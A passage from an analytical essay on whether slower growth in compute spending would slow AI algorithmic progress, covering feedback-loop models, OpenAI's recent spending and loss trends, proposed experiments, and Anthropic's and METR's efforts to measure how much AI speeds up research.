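If progress slowed in proportion to compute, 1.7-fold growth would lengthen the 18 months to 47. In Gan's model, it adds only six months because the improving AI makes up for most of the missing compute. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and assumed the tenfold gain and the square root, so the table shows what such a feedback loop would imply and is not evidence that one will happen.

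The timing of a slowdown therefore matters as much as its size. If spending reaches its ceiling before AI can do most of the research, progress could slow for years, because labs would have less compute for the experiments that might have led to such AI. If it reaches the ceiling afterward, the effect could be small. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for a lab to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That training could still require a lot of compute.

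### What would settle the question

The most direct test would vary compute and labor separately. A lab could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare the efficiency gains they find. If a team with half the compute finds nearly as many, slower spending growth would do little harm to algorithmic progress. If it finds about half as many, compute is the bottleneck. The lab could repeat the test with more AI researchers and the same compute to see whether AI labor can substitute for experiments.

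OpenAI's recent history offers a cruder test. Its spending on research compute rose only about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, which bought roughly 2.5 times as much compute. That is well below fourfold growth, so under the time-horizon model, progress should have slowed within months, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. This is weak evidence against proportionality, because the spending figures are rough, pretraining loss isn't the time horizon, and OpenAI was increasing its budget again by then.

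Labs would have to test the same new methods at several sizes of training run to find out how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would let outsiders judge this. If the gains are about as large in small runs as in big ones, labs could keep most of their algorithmic progress after training runs stop growing.

Anthropic proposes to report publicly the share of its AI research that AI performs, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figure. If that share rises sharply but algorithmic progress does not, something else, most likely compute, is limiting that progress.

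More detailed evidence exists inside the labs, but it may not settle the question soon. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what it meant.
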